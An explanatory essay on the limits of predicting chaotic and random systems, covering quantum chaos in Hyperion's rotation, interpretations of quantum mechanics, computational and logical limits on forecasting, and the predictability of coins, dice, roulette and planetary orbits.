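The same reasoning leads to the seemingly absurd result that quantum effects should appear in a moon's rotation within decades. Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn with an average radius of about 142 km, tumbles chaotically as it orbits. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, took its Lyapunov time as about 100 days and calculated its angular momentum as about 2 × 10⁵⁸ times ħ. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 134, so quantum effects should appear after about 134 Lyapunov times, or 37 years, although the size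 of the number might suggest they would stay negligible for longer than the age of the universe. Zurek and Paz assumed a shorter Lyapunov time and got about 20 years.

Berry expected quantum mechanics to end Hyperion's chaos after 37 years. The states Hyperion might be in, given what we have measured, form a small patch in the space of possible states. Chaos stretches the patch and folds it into ever thinner tendrils, while its total area stays the same. In classical mechanics this can continue forever. Quantum mechanics blurs any detail with an area smaller than about Planck's constant, h (equal to 2πħ). Once the tendrils are that thin, further folding produces no new detail.

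Energy levels lead to the same conclusion. An isolated object confined to a limited range of motion can have only certain energies, and the differences between them set the frequencies at which its quantum state oscillates. A combination of fixed frequencies can be complicated, but it cannot be chaotic. Strictly speaking, an isolated quantum system of this kind has no chaos, so Hyperion's erratic tumbling should become more orderly. Berry remarked that nobody expected astronomers to start seeing this after 2020.

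His explanation is that Hyperion is not isolated, because sunlight falls on it. A photon of visible light carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Hyperion's rotation about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules, so astronomers can ignore single photons when they calculate how the moon turns. But the gap between Hyperion's neighbouring energy levels is only about 10⁻³⁹ joules, a tiny fraction of a photon's energy.

The quantum suppression of chaos depends on interference, in which parts of a wave reinforce or cancel each other according to their phases, or how their crests line up. Berry estimates that one photon shifts the phases by roughly ten billion full cycles. Photons arrive at random, about one every 10⁻³⁰ seconds, so the reinforcements and cancellations average out. This loss of interference through contact with the surroundings is called decoherence, and it allows the tumbling to remain chaotic.

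Berry put the time this takes at 10⁻⁵³ seconds, and his *Singular Limits* (2002) gave 10⁻⁵⁰ seconds. He warned readers not to take the exact value of the first figure seriously. Both times are far shorter than the gap between one photon and the next. The more reliable result is that a single photon is enough.

Berry also called the common claim that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty misleading. Chaos magnifies any uncertainty, but quantum mechanics also has a smoothing effect that would eventually stop the chaos if the system were isolated from its surroundings. This complicates Heninger's account of pinball but does not make the ball's path predictable, because decoherence does not keep the ball on a single path. In Park's description, decoherence turns a spreading wave packet into many narrow packets that no longer interfere with one another, and chaos then stretches and splits each of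 those.

Decoherence is not only a matter of ignorance, even though Zurek and Paz define the environment as whatever the observer cannot follow. As Schlosshauer explains, decoherence preserves the superposition, the combination of different orientations in one quantum state, and spreads it over Hyperion and everything that has interacted with it. A forecaster who somehow tracked every photon as well would therefore have a larger superposition to describe and still no single orientation to predict.

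Physicists disagree about how much of this explanation is necessary. Wiebe and Ballentine, in *The Quantum Mechanics of Hyperion*, argued that comparing a wave packet with one classical path is a mistake, because quantum mechanics describes only probabilities. They instead compared quantum and classical probabilities in a simplified model of the moon. The moon's real value of S/ħ was too large to simulate, so they extrapolated from much smaller values. The estimated differences were far too small for any realistic instrument to detect, even without decoherence, so they concluded that decoherence is not essential.

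Schlosshauer replied that they had answered a different question, because matching probabilities does not explain why we see Hyperion in one orientation. Park accepts the calculation but agrees that this question remains. The dispute matters less to a forecaster than to a philosopher of physics, since on both accounts quantum theory gives only probabilities for Hyperion's orientation in the distant future.

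### Whether the outcome exists beforehand

Quantum theory describes a wave function spread over many outcomes, but observers see only one. Physicists call explaining this the measurement problem. According to *Decoherence, the measurement problem and realism*, many commentators, including some who work on decoherence, deny that decoherence solves it. The proposed solutions, known as interpretations of quantum mechanics, differ on whether there is any fact beforehand that would tell a perfect predictor which outcome an observer will see.

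In collapse interpretations, the wave function jumps at random to one of the possible outcomes. Nothing fixes the outcome before the jump, so the uncertainty is aleatory in the strictest sense. Even if Laplace's demon knew the complete state of the universe and all its laws, it could not predict where the pinball would end up.

In the many-worlds interpretation, proposed by the physicist Hugh Everett, the wave function never collapses. It evolves deterministically, and every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The demon could therefore calculate the whole future, including all the branches. But the question "Where will I see the ball?" has no single answer, because each possible answer will be true for one of the asker's successors. Laplace's kind of prediction therefore fails even though the universe is deterministic. Heninger calls working out which branch you should expect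 to find yourself on "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem", even for a superintelligence.

The pilot-wave interpretation, developed by the physicist David Bohm in 1952, comes closest to Laplace's view. Particles always have exact positions, and the wave function guides their motion by a deterministic law. The ball's final position is therefore fixed in advance, and a demon that knew every particle's position could calculate it, but observers inside the universe cannot learn the positions that precisely. As Park explains, the theory reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics if the particles start out distributed according to the square of the wave function. The theory's laws then preserve that distribution. An observer who could locate particles more finely could predict results better than quantum mechanics allows, and no experiment has done so. The uncertainty is epistemic,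 but no instrument can remove it if the theory is correct and particles have this distribution.

All three interpretations give the same odds to anyone betting on the pinball. They differ on whether an observer outside the physical world, with the knowledge Laplace imagined, could do better.

### Is everyday chance quantum?

Quantum uncertainty, which may be irreducible, might also explain the randomness of coins, dice and cards. Albrecht and Phillips claim that every successful practical use of probability to describe physical randomness can be traced to quantum mechanics. On their view, when we say that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, we are using a convenient shortcut to estimate a quantum probability, although we think we are expressing ignorance of classical details.

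Albrecht and Phillips's main example is a tossed coin. The timing of the nerve signal that triggers the toss is uncertain by about a millisecond. Earlier work had attributed this to random changes in the number of open ion channels, the tiny pores in a nerve cell's membrane. The channels open and close as surrounding water molecules jostle them, and Albrecht and Phillips had already argued that the randomness in the water's motion is quantum.

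They then worked out how far the coin would turn in that time. Suppose the hand moves upwards at speed v_h, and the flip gives the coin a further speed v_f. A timing error of δt in the nerve changes the flight time by δt × v_h/(v_h + v_f). The catch adds a similar error, which makes the combined error √2 times as large. A coin of diameter d, struck at its edge, spins 4v_f/(πd) times per second. With both speeds at 5 metres per second, a diameter of 1 cm and a nerve error of 1 millisecond, the uncertainty is about half a turn, which is enough to swap heads and tails.

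These inputs are generous, since the coin would leave the hand at 10 metres per second, rise about 5 metres and spin more than 600 times per second. For a coin 2.4 cm across that rises a more ordinary 30 cm, with the launch speed again divided equally between hand and flip, the same formulas give only about a twentieth of a turn. This smaller figure doesn't refute the claim, because nerve noise probably also affects how hard the thumb strikes the coin, and the formulas leave that out. Albrecht and Phillips say they neglected significant factors and offer only a plausibility argument.

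They also acknowledge that nobody could check every die, card and wheel, so they invite a counterexample, which would be a useful probability in a system fully isolated from quantum noise. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit of π. Mathematics fixes the digit, so no quantum event can change it, but someone who hasn't looked it up would reasonably give each possible value a probability of one in ten.

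Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness lies in the choice of which digit to bet on. Anyone who knows π well enough can pick places where the digit is 1 and win every time. The bet is fair only if the choice of place has nothing to do with the digit found there. People make that choice with their neurons, or perhaps with a roulette wheel, and in their view quantum noise in these processes makes the choice independent of the digit.

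This works better for a long series of bets than for a single one. Someone might choose the millionth place because a million is a round number. A nerve signal arriving a millisecond late would not change that choice, but a person who did not know the digit could still sensibly give each possibility a one in ten chance. Albrecht and Phillips could answer that their claim covers only randomness in physical systems, and they do exclude the probabilities that scientists assign to rival theories before seeing any data. That would protect their thesis by narrowing it, since some useful probabilities would then express only ignorance.

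For forecasting, the size of the quantum contribution matters more than its presence. Quantum noise may well have some influence on every coin toss, but if other errors are much larger, a better-informed predictor can still improve on even odds by reducing them. The thesis would rule this out only where quantum noise alone is enough to make the result unpredictable, as it plausibly is for air molecules but perhaps not for an ordinary coin.

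### Classical physics without determinism

Some philosophers and physicists doubt that classical physics is deterministic. The discussion so far has assumed that it is, and that quantum mechanics is the only source of real chance.

The philosopher John Norton devised a case in which Newton's laws seem to leave the future open. A ball sits motionless at the exact top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by (2/(3g)) r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In suitable units, this slope gives the ball an acceleration equal to the square root of r:

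r″ = √r

One solution is that r stays at zero and the ball never moves. But the ball can also stay at the top until some arbitrary time T and then slide off according to

r = (t − T)⁴/144

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so the second motion also obeys Newton's law. The law does not determine T or the direction of the slide, or even their probabilities. The motion is easier to understand in reverse. If someone slides a ball up the dome at just the right speed, it reaches the top in a finite time and stops there, and Newton's laws also allow the reverse of that motion.

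Unlike a chaotic system, where similar states have different futures, Norton's dome allows many futures from the same state, which contradicts determinism. Critics answer that the dome is not a legitimate Newtonian system. The theorem that normally guarantees a unique future requires that the force not change infinitely steeply with position, but at the top of the dome it does. The philosopher David Malament noted that the surface's curvature becomes infinite there, and argued that physicists have no agreed definition of a Newtonian system that would settle whether the dome counts as one.

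The dome does not affect forecasting in practice, because nobody can build a perfect dome out of atoms, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents a ball from being exactly at the top and exactly at rest.

The physicists Nicolas Gisin and Flavio Del Santo doubt that chaotic systems in general have exact states for an instrument to measure. Classical mechanics describes a position by a real number, which has infinitely many digits. For almost all such numbers, no finite rule can generate the digits, so an exact position would contain infinite information. They argue that a finite region of space cannot hold that much. In their alternative version of classical physics, only finitely many digits of a position have definite values at any time. Each later digit has only a propensity, an objective tendency to take one value or another, and acquires a definite value as time passes. If they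 are right, the digits that a forecaster lacks in the doubling map may not have definite values yet, and chaos produces real chance even without quantum mechanics.

One objection is that physicists can use real numbers to describe a position without believing that nature stores their digits. The digits also depend on arbitrary choices, such as the unit of length. A length that needs infinitely many digits in one unit may need only one in another. The proposal also needs an account of when and how an unsettled digit acquires its value, which gives classical physics a version of the measurement problem. This version of mechanics was designed to match the ordinary one in every practical test, so experiments give no reason to prefer it, and the prediction horizon is the same under both.

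## Could unlimited computing power carry out Laplace's calculation?

Laplace's demon has to know the state of the world and then calculate what follows from it. Even if positions have exact values and a computer can have as many of their digits as it needs, it still has to do the arithmetic. Chaos makes this harder too, because the computer has to round its numbers and the rounding errors grow.

### How many digits the calculation needs

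By the horizon formula, a computer that forecasts for a time T with a final error of at most Δ must keep its rounding errors below about Δe^(−λT). If Δ is a fraction of the system's size, the number of decimal digits it must carry is about

digits ≈ λT/ln 10 + log₁₀(1/Δ)

This comes to 0.43 digits for each Lyapunov time, plus the digits wanted in the answer. Most scientific programs use double precision, which holds about 16 digits, so they can track a chaotic system for at most 37 Lyapunov times.

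A forecast twice as long needs about twice as many digits. Each extra digit requires a measuring instrument to be ten times more precise, but a computer only has to store a longer number. With ordinary long multiplication, numbers twice as long take four times the work. The longer forecast also has twice as many steps, so the total work grows about eightfold. If the digits of the starting state are available, chaos alone does not make the calculation infeasible.

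Three bodies attracting each other by gravity provide a good test, because the equations are short and the motion can be extremely chaotic. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated 1,212 such systems, each with three equal masses released from rest. In a typical run, the bodies swing around each other until one escapes, leaving the other two as a pair. The researchers then reversed every velocity and ran the simulation for the same length of time. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so in an exact calculation the bodies would return to where they started. If they missed by more than about a thousandth of the system's size, the numerical errors were too large, and the researchers repeated the run more accurately.

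The program carried about 300 digits throughout, and the researchers varied its tolerance, which controls the error it accepts at each step. With a tolerance close to double precision, about half the systems failed to return. An earlier group had found a similar failure rate and concluded that no amount of computer time would solve those cases. But when Boekholt and his colleagues tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁷⁰, only about 1% still failed. Most of the cases thought unsolvable had just needed greater precision, although the longest run took a month.

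The share that fails is roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power 0.029, so halving that share takes about ten more digits of accuracy. The share falls this slowly because the systems differ enormously in how much they amplify an error. Some break up quickly, while others go through a long series of strong encounters among all three bodies. The crude and accurate runs gave statistically indistinguishable spreads of lifetimes, even though the same starting positions could lead to very different lifetimes in the two sets.

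Boekholt and colleagues then applied their result to three black holes, each of a million solar masses, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. They estimated that up to 5% of such systems that start without rotation would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, is the scale at which physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to become equally important. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) had already argued that positions are inherently uncertain below this scale, and that three-body chaos turns the uncertainty into large-scale randomness. A computer could carry the extra digits, but the black holes' positions might not be defined that precisely.

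This argument relies on a guess about quantum gravity, for which nobody has a complete theory. Ordinary quantum mechanics gives a similar result. The formula that gave the quantum limit for billiard balls can be applied to one of these black holes over the roughly 42,000 years it takes to cross the system. The uncertainty is about 10⁻²⁹ m, a million times the Planck length, which would raise the unpredictable share from 5% to about 7%.

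The share is much larger for systems that rotate. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that rotation makes the systems more chaotic, because rotating systems last longer before breaking up and can also amplify errors faster. They had expected rotation to make the systems less chaotic by keeping the bodies further apart. About 30% of the rotating black-hole systems would magnify a Planck length to their own size. The figure was about 50% for dust grains a millimetre apart, because a Planck length needs less magnification to reach a millimetre than to reach a parsec.

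In most cases, the gravity of distant stars would spoil the forecast first. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart calculated that one ordinary star, a thousand parsecs away, shifts the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres. In between 49% and 77% of the systems, depending on their rotation, that shift would grow as large as the system itself. The calculation would have to include such stars, and a galaxy contains billions of them.

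In other three-body systems, no microscopic disturbance changes the outcome. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos amid the gravitational three-body problem* (2024) describes a map of outcomes in which neighbouring starting positions differed by 1/320 of a Planck length. Even at that scale, the map contained both chaotic regions and regular ones, where a tiny shift in starting position does not change how the system ends.

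### How much computing the universe allows

A real computer also has to obey physics. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated the most that any physical system could compute. Quantum mechanics limits its speed, because a system needs energy to change from one distinct state to another. With energy E, it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. For a kilogram of matter with all its mass counted as energy, this is about 5 × 10⁵⁰. The system's memory, in bits, is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of distinct quantum states it can occupy.

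To apply the speed limit to the universe, Lloyd took the energy of all the matter whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang. If ρ is the density of matter, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe, then

operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

This matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate is that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed around 10³¹ operations.

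Calculating the motion of a few bodies comes nowhere near these limits. Storing a number to a thousand digits takes about 3,300 bits, and that precision is enough to track a chaotic system for 2,300 Lyapunov times.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and each needs six numbers to describe its position and velocity. On the figures used earlier for air, a molecule collides about once a nanosecond, and each collision multiplies an error by about 4,250, so the forecast loses 3.6 digits of accuracy. To forecast every molecule's path for one second, a computer would have to start with 3.6 billion digits for each number, or about 5 × 10³² digits in all. By Lloyd's formula for memory, the air itself can hold only about 10²⁴ bits, roughly a billionth of what the classical calculation needs.

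Lloyd's totals are also lower bounds on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe. A computer inside the universe cannot meet them, because it is only part of what it has to simulate. If it has n bits of memory and the rest of the world has m, together they have 2^(n+m) possible states, but the computer's memory can distinguish only 2ⁿ. A very regular world could be recorded in fewer bits, just as one line can describe a billion identical atoms in a row, but most possible states have no such short description.

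A map of England, spread out on the ground in England, could contain a complete picture of itself only if it had infinitely fine detail, because that picture would have to contain a smaller one, and so on. A finite number of bits cannot record that much detail. Laplace's intelligence avoids the problem by being outside the world it describes. A machine inside the world can still forecast a comet or a pinball, because that doesn't require a record of everything else.

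### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Even with infinite memory and exact starting positions, no computer could answer every question about a bouncing ball. The reason comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the machine writes in the cell, whether the head moves left or right, and which internal state the machine enters next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program.

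No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to the program's own text, then halted if the answer was "runs forever" and ran forever if the answer was "halts", so the algorithm would be wrong about that program.

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore suggested that a ball bouncing in three dimensions could carry out any computation, but thought simpler systems might not be able to. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proved that a flat table is enough. The table has fixed walls and a single point-sized ball, whose position stores the whole tape of a Turing machine.

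The tape can be written as a number in base 3, with the digit 0 for each 0 and the digit 2 for each 1. The first digit comes from the middle cell, and the rest come alternately from the cells to its left and right, moving outward. If the middle cell and the cell to its right hold 1s and all the others hold 0s, the number is 0.202 in base 3, which equals 2/3 + 2/27, or 20/27. Leaving out the digit 1 creates gaps between the possible positions that the table's designer needs later.

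The ball's position also has to show where the head is, so Miranda and Ramos divide a line one unit long into separate intervals, one for each position of the head, and shrink the tape's number to fit the appropriate interval. With the head at the middle cell, 20/27 becomes (1 + 20/27)/3, and the ball crosses the line at that point, about 0.580.

Moving the head one cell to the right means sending the ball from x to x/3 + 2/3, which is about 0.860 in this example. Two parabolic walls can do this. The first reflects parallel paths towards a single point, its focus. The second has the same focus and makes the paths parallel again, but closer together.

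To read the tape, the ball bounces off a wall made of many small, straight facets. Facets at positions that encode a 0 in the head's cell slope one way, and those at positions that encode a 1 slope the other way, so the ball goes down a different corridor for each symbol. Tilting a facet slightly more or less shifts the ball sideways just enough to change one digit of its position, which writes a new symbol. The facets join smoothly in the gaps between the possible positions. Each corridor leads to the line for the machine's next internal state, and the process repeats.

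If the program halts, the ball hits a final wall head-on and goes back the way it came, so its motion repeats forever. If the program never halts, the ball never reaches that wall and never repeats its path. No algorithm can therefore always determine whether the ball ever reaches a given region, or whether its path is periodic, because either algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

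The theorem concerns whether the ball will ever reach the region, with no time limit. Whether it will do so within a million bounces can be settled by calculating a million bounces. The unlimited question is also easy to settle for many starting positions, since the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all of them. Miranda and Ramos describe this obstacle as separate from chaos, because it remains even when the starting position is exact.

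Nobody could build the table, because its facets would have to be too small. When the head is k cells to the right of the middle, the facets are 3^−(3k+2) units wide. If the line is a metre long, they are narrower than an atom by the seventh cell and narrower than a proton by the tenth. Any uncertainty in the ball's position also erases part of the tape.

Miranda and Ramos suggest, by analogy only, that similar questions about planets, such as whether one will ever escape its star, might be undecidable too. They also point out that smooth forces can approximate hard walls as closely as one likes, which makes the result seem more physically realistic. But the approximation is guaranteed only over a finite time, and the theorem concerns an infinite one.

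The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram made a related proposal, called computational irreducibility. When a single planet orbits a star, a formula gives its position in a thousand years, with no need to calculate its positions in between. Wolfram proposed that many processes have no such shortcut, so finding their state after a million steps takes about a million steps of calculation. This would rule out the single formula that Laplace imagined, at least for those processes, but a forecaster doesn't need one if the computer runs faster than the system. A computer can calculate 20 pinball bounces long before the ball makes them. Irreducibility becomes an obstacle when the system is so large or so fast that no computer can run ahead of it, as with the molecules in a litre of air.

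### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The program that does the opposite of what an algorithm says has a simple physical counterpart. Connect a lamp to a predictor's screen so that the lamp turns on if the screen shows "off", and stays off if the screen shows "on". Then ask the predictor to display what the lamp will do. If P is the prediction, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the lamp's response is 1 − P. A correct prediction would require

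P = 1 − P

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this. More knowledge or faster calculation makes no difference.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine could fully predict its own future, even under classical physics, and Michael Scriven later gave a version of the argument closer to the lamp example. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael, 2016) replaces the lamp with a person. Someone who claims to know all the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe tells you what you are about to do, and your policy is to do the opposite. Most people would say that nothing prevents you from doing so, and Ismael argues that this freedom is compatible with deterministic laws.

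Even in a deterministic world, a forecast can affect what people do once they hear it, and what they do affects what happens. To think otherwise is to confuse determinism with fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the view that events are destined to happen no matter what we do.

The lamp is easy to predict from outside. Suppose the predictor is programmed to display "off" whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. The lamp then turns on, and anyone who knew the program could have predicted this. Even the predictor could print the correct answer, "on", and seal it in an envelope, as long as the lamp responds only to the screen.

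Keeping the forecast secret may not be enough. In Scriven's version, the person making the choice has the same information and computing power as the predictor, and so can work out the forecast and act against it. The predictor would then need to know more or calculate faster.

*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right when the forecast does not affect the system, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. The argument is less convincing when a forecaster has to publish forecasts to people who can respond to them, because forecasting is then one of the causes of the outcome.

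Many public forecasts can still come true, because people seldom do the opposite of whatever is predicted, as the lamp does. Suppose a traffic service announces that a share x of drivers will take the bridge, and the share that actually does so is 0.8 − 0.6x, because some drivers avoid a busy bridge. If the service announces 50%, then 50% of drivers take the bridge. Whenever the response changes smoothly with the announced share, at least one forecast will come true after it is announced. The lamp has no such forecast because it can only be on or off.

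*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extended the argument to every device that observes, predicts or remembers. Wolpert defined an inference device as anything that can be set up in various ways and then gives a yes-or-no conclusion. He proved that for every such device, there is a yes-or-no question it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly, however it is set up.

His example is a computer in a deterministic universe that shows "yes" or "no" at a certain moment. H is the set of all states the universe could be in an hour later if the screen shows "yes". The computer must predict whether the universe will be outside H at that time. If it shows "yes", the universe will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside H, so that answer is wrong too. The argument doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even if the computer is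 more powerful than any Turing machine or has the correct answer programmed into it beforehand.

The theorem would still apply if we added a second demon to answer the question that the first cannot, and an overseer to choose between them. Wolpert considered this arrangement in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). The two demons and their overseer together form another inference device, so there is some further question that they cannot answer either.

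How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. The question about H is phrased as a question about the universe an hour later, but it is about the computer's own screen. Wolpert also proved that for any single question, some possible device answers it correctly, and he acknowledged that his limits, though unavoidable, are often irrelevant in practice. They do not prevent a computer from predicting a pinball's motion if the computer's answer doesn't affect the ball.

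## Which seemingly random or chaotic events have been predicted, and how far ahead?

Gamblers have predicted roulette well enough to win money, and astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can predict where the Earth will be on its orbit in 100 million years. These differences depend mostly on the ratio of the event's length to the Lyapunov time. An error grows about sevenfold during the event if the ratio is 2, so ordinary measurements are good enough, but it grows about 500 million-fold if the ratio is 20. A forecast loses 0.43 decimal digits of accuracy for each unit of the ratio.

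The table gives approximate ratios for several events. For the pinball and the die, the ratio comes from adding the logarithms of the growth factors at each bounce.

| Event | Length ÷ Lyapunov time | Digits lost to chaos |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss that ends in the hand | 0 | 0 |
| Roulette ball, until it reaches the deflectors | 0 | 0 |
| Inner planets, next 1,000 years | 0.0002 | almost none |
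| Die falling 10 cm, three bounces | 9 | 4 |
| Heninger's pinball, 12 bounces | 19 | 8 |
| Inner planets, next 100 million years | 20 | 9 |
| Inner planets, next 5 billion years | 1,000 | 430 |

### Coins

A coin in the air is not chaotic. The mathematician Joseph Keller studied an ideal coin of zero thickness, which spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand with upward speed u and returns to the same height, it is in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it spins at a rate ω, it turns through an angle of

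φ = 2uω/g

A 1% error in either the speed or the spin changes this angle by 1%. A coin that makes exactly 20 turns shows the same face as long as the angle is right to within a quarter of a turn, which is 1.25% of the total. People don't flip coins that consistently, but a machine can. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004) reported that a coin launched exactly the same way lands exactly the same way.

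Predicting a faster toss takes more precision, because the same percentage error becomes a larger fraction of a turn. Keller proved that his ideal coin becomes perfectly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin (Physics Today, 2011). In that limit, launches that give heads and launches that give tails are so finely interleaved that any spread of launches covers both equally.

Real coins also wobble, and Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out what this does to the odds. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the face that starts on top. While the coin is in the air, its angular momentum points in a fixed direction, and the arrow circles around that direction at a constant angle ψ. If the arrow starts out pointing straight up, its vertical component after a time t is

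cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos(ωt)

The starting face is on top whenever this is positive. With ψ at 90 degrees, the first term vanishes and each face is on top half the time. At any smaller angle the first term is positive, which gives the starting face more time on top. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) describes this geometrically, as a circle that has shifted towards the starting side. For angles between 45 and 90 degrees, the starting face is on top for a share of the time equal to

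1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

A tossed coin has a 51% chance of landing on its starting side if the angle between its angular momentum and a line perpendicular to its face is 80 degrees. If the angle is below 45 degrees, the coin never turns over, although a casual observer may think it does. Diaconis and his colleagues measured the wobble in ordinary tosses, using high-speed video and coins with ribbons attached, and predicted that coins would land on their starting side about 51% of the time.

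*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction with 350,757 tosses by 48 people. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time. They landed heads 50.0% of the time, so they showed no sign of bias toward heads or tails.

Individual results ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. If wobble alone explained the bias, the highest figure would correspond to an angle of about 61 degrees. These differences between people may explain an earlier, seemingly inconclusive experiment in which one person got 51.2% in 20,000 tosses and another got 50.1%. The bias shrank as people tossed more coins, perhaps because practice reduces the wobble.

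Someone who knows which side of a coin started on top could win about 1.5 cents per dollar by betting on that side at even odds. The bet is still fair for anyone who doesn't know, so what Diaconis told Science News, that "you can't toss a coin fairly" however vigorously you throw it, is true only for someone who knows the starting side.

### Dice

A die is harder to predict because it bounces. Suppose it lands on one edge, on a hard, smooth table. A small error in its angle moves the edge sideways relative to the die's centre, so the table gives the die a slightly different spin. The error in spin then turns into a larger error in angle during the next hop. For a die of width a that falls from a height h and rebounds at half its speed, a rough calculation puts the growth at

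growth per bounce ≈ 13h/a

For a 16 mm die that falls 10 cm, the first bounce multiplies the error by about 80. The die then rises only a quarter as high, so the second bounce multiplies it by about 20 and the third by about 5. After that the die barely leaves the table. The three bounces together multiply the error by about 8,000.

A forecaster must know the die's final angle to within about 45 degrees to predict which face it lands on. Someone who knows the starting angle to a tenth of a degree can predict the die's motion through one bounce, when the error reaches 8 degrees, but not through two. Precision of a hundredth of a degree is enough for two bounces, and a thousandth for all three. A higher throw needs more precision because it has more bounces and each one magnifies the error more.

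Even so, few throws are completely unpredictable statistically. In *The three-dimensional dynamics of the die throw*, Kapitaniak and colleagues (2012) compared a mechanical model with high-speed film. They found that at realistic energies a die was more likely to land on the face that started lowest than on any other, a bias much like the coin's.

### Roulette

In roulette, the croupier sends a ball around a sloping track in the opposite direction to the spinning wheel. The ball eventually drops towards the wheel, hits metal deflectors and bounces into a numbered pocket. Casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball is moving, so a gambler can measure the motion before betting.

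Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, modelled the ball's motion up to the deflectors. The ball stays against the outer rim as long as its angular speed is above a critical value,

ω_c = √(g tan α / r)

where α is the slope of the track and r is the radius of the rim. If friction slows the ball at a steady rate d from an initial angular speed ω₀, it leaves the rim after a time

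t = (ω₀ − ω_c)/d

On a level roulette table, the ball always leaves the rim at the same speed, however hard the croupier launched it. Its descent to the deflectors is therefore always the same, and only the timing varies. Errors in the initial measurements affect the predicted position linearly or quadratically, not exponentially. The deflectors and the walls between pockets then scatter the ball, so a gambler aims to predict a region of the wheel rather than a single pocket.

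The mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a small wearable computer to predict roulette in the early 1960s. Thorp found that about a third of the wheels he studied in Las Vegas were tilted enough to help. With a tilt of only 0.2 degrees, there is a large part of the rim from which the ball never falls. According to Small and Tse, Thorp claimed that a gambler could expect to gain 15% on such a wheel without a computer and 44% with one. By comparison, someone betting at random on a European wheel loses 2.7% on average. In the late 1970s, the physicists Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and their colleagues took a computer hidden in a shoe to casinos on the Las Vegas Strip. In 2004, police arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones, but they had broken no law and kept the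 money.

Small and Tse tested two methods on a casino-grade wheel. In the first, one of them pressed a button each time the ball and wheel passed a fixed point. This predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials. A winning bet spread over 18 pockets returns twice the stake, so the expected return was

2 × 13/22 − 1 = 18%

This is weak evidence for an edge of that size. Small and Tse put the probability that chance alone would explain the result below 15%, but by the binomial formula a random bettor would get 13 or more right about 22% of the time.

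Small and Tse tested their second method, which used a camera above the wheel, on 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would suggest, and less often than chance would suggest in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it. They counted how often the ball landed at each of the 37 possible distances from the predicted pocket. Seven of those counts fell outside the range that chance should produce 90% of the time, and chance alone would put about 4 outside it. The final bounces evidently destroy most of the information about where the ball will land, but not all of it. Small and Tse concluded that the margin for profit was slim and that a casino could remove it with minor adjustments to the wheel or to the way the croupier plays the ball.

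### The Solar System

The planets stay predictable for much longer than dice or pinballs, but only because their Lyapunov time is so long. For the inner planets, Mercury to Mars, it is about five million years. A century is a fifty-thousandth of that, so chaos barely affects eclipse forecasts, and Laplace could cite Halley's comet as evidence for perfect prediction.

Over 100 million years the ratio reaches 20. At that rate, a one-kilometre error in the Earth's position grows to nearly 500 million kilometres, more than the width of its orbit. The Earth will almost certainly still be close to its present orbit, but nobody can predict where on the orbit it will be. Knowing its position to a metre instead of a kilometre would extend the forecast by only about 35 million years.

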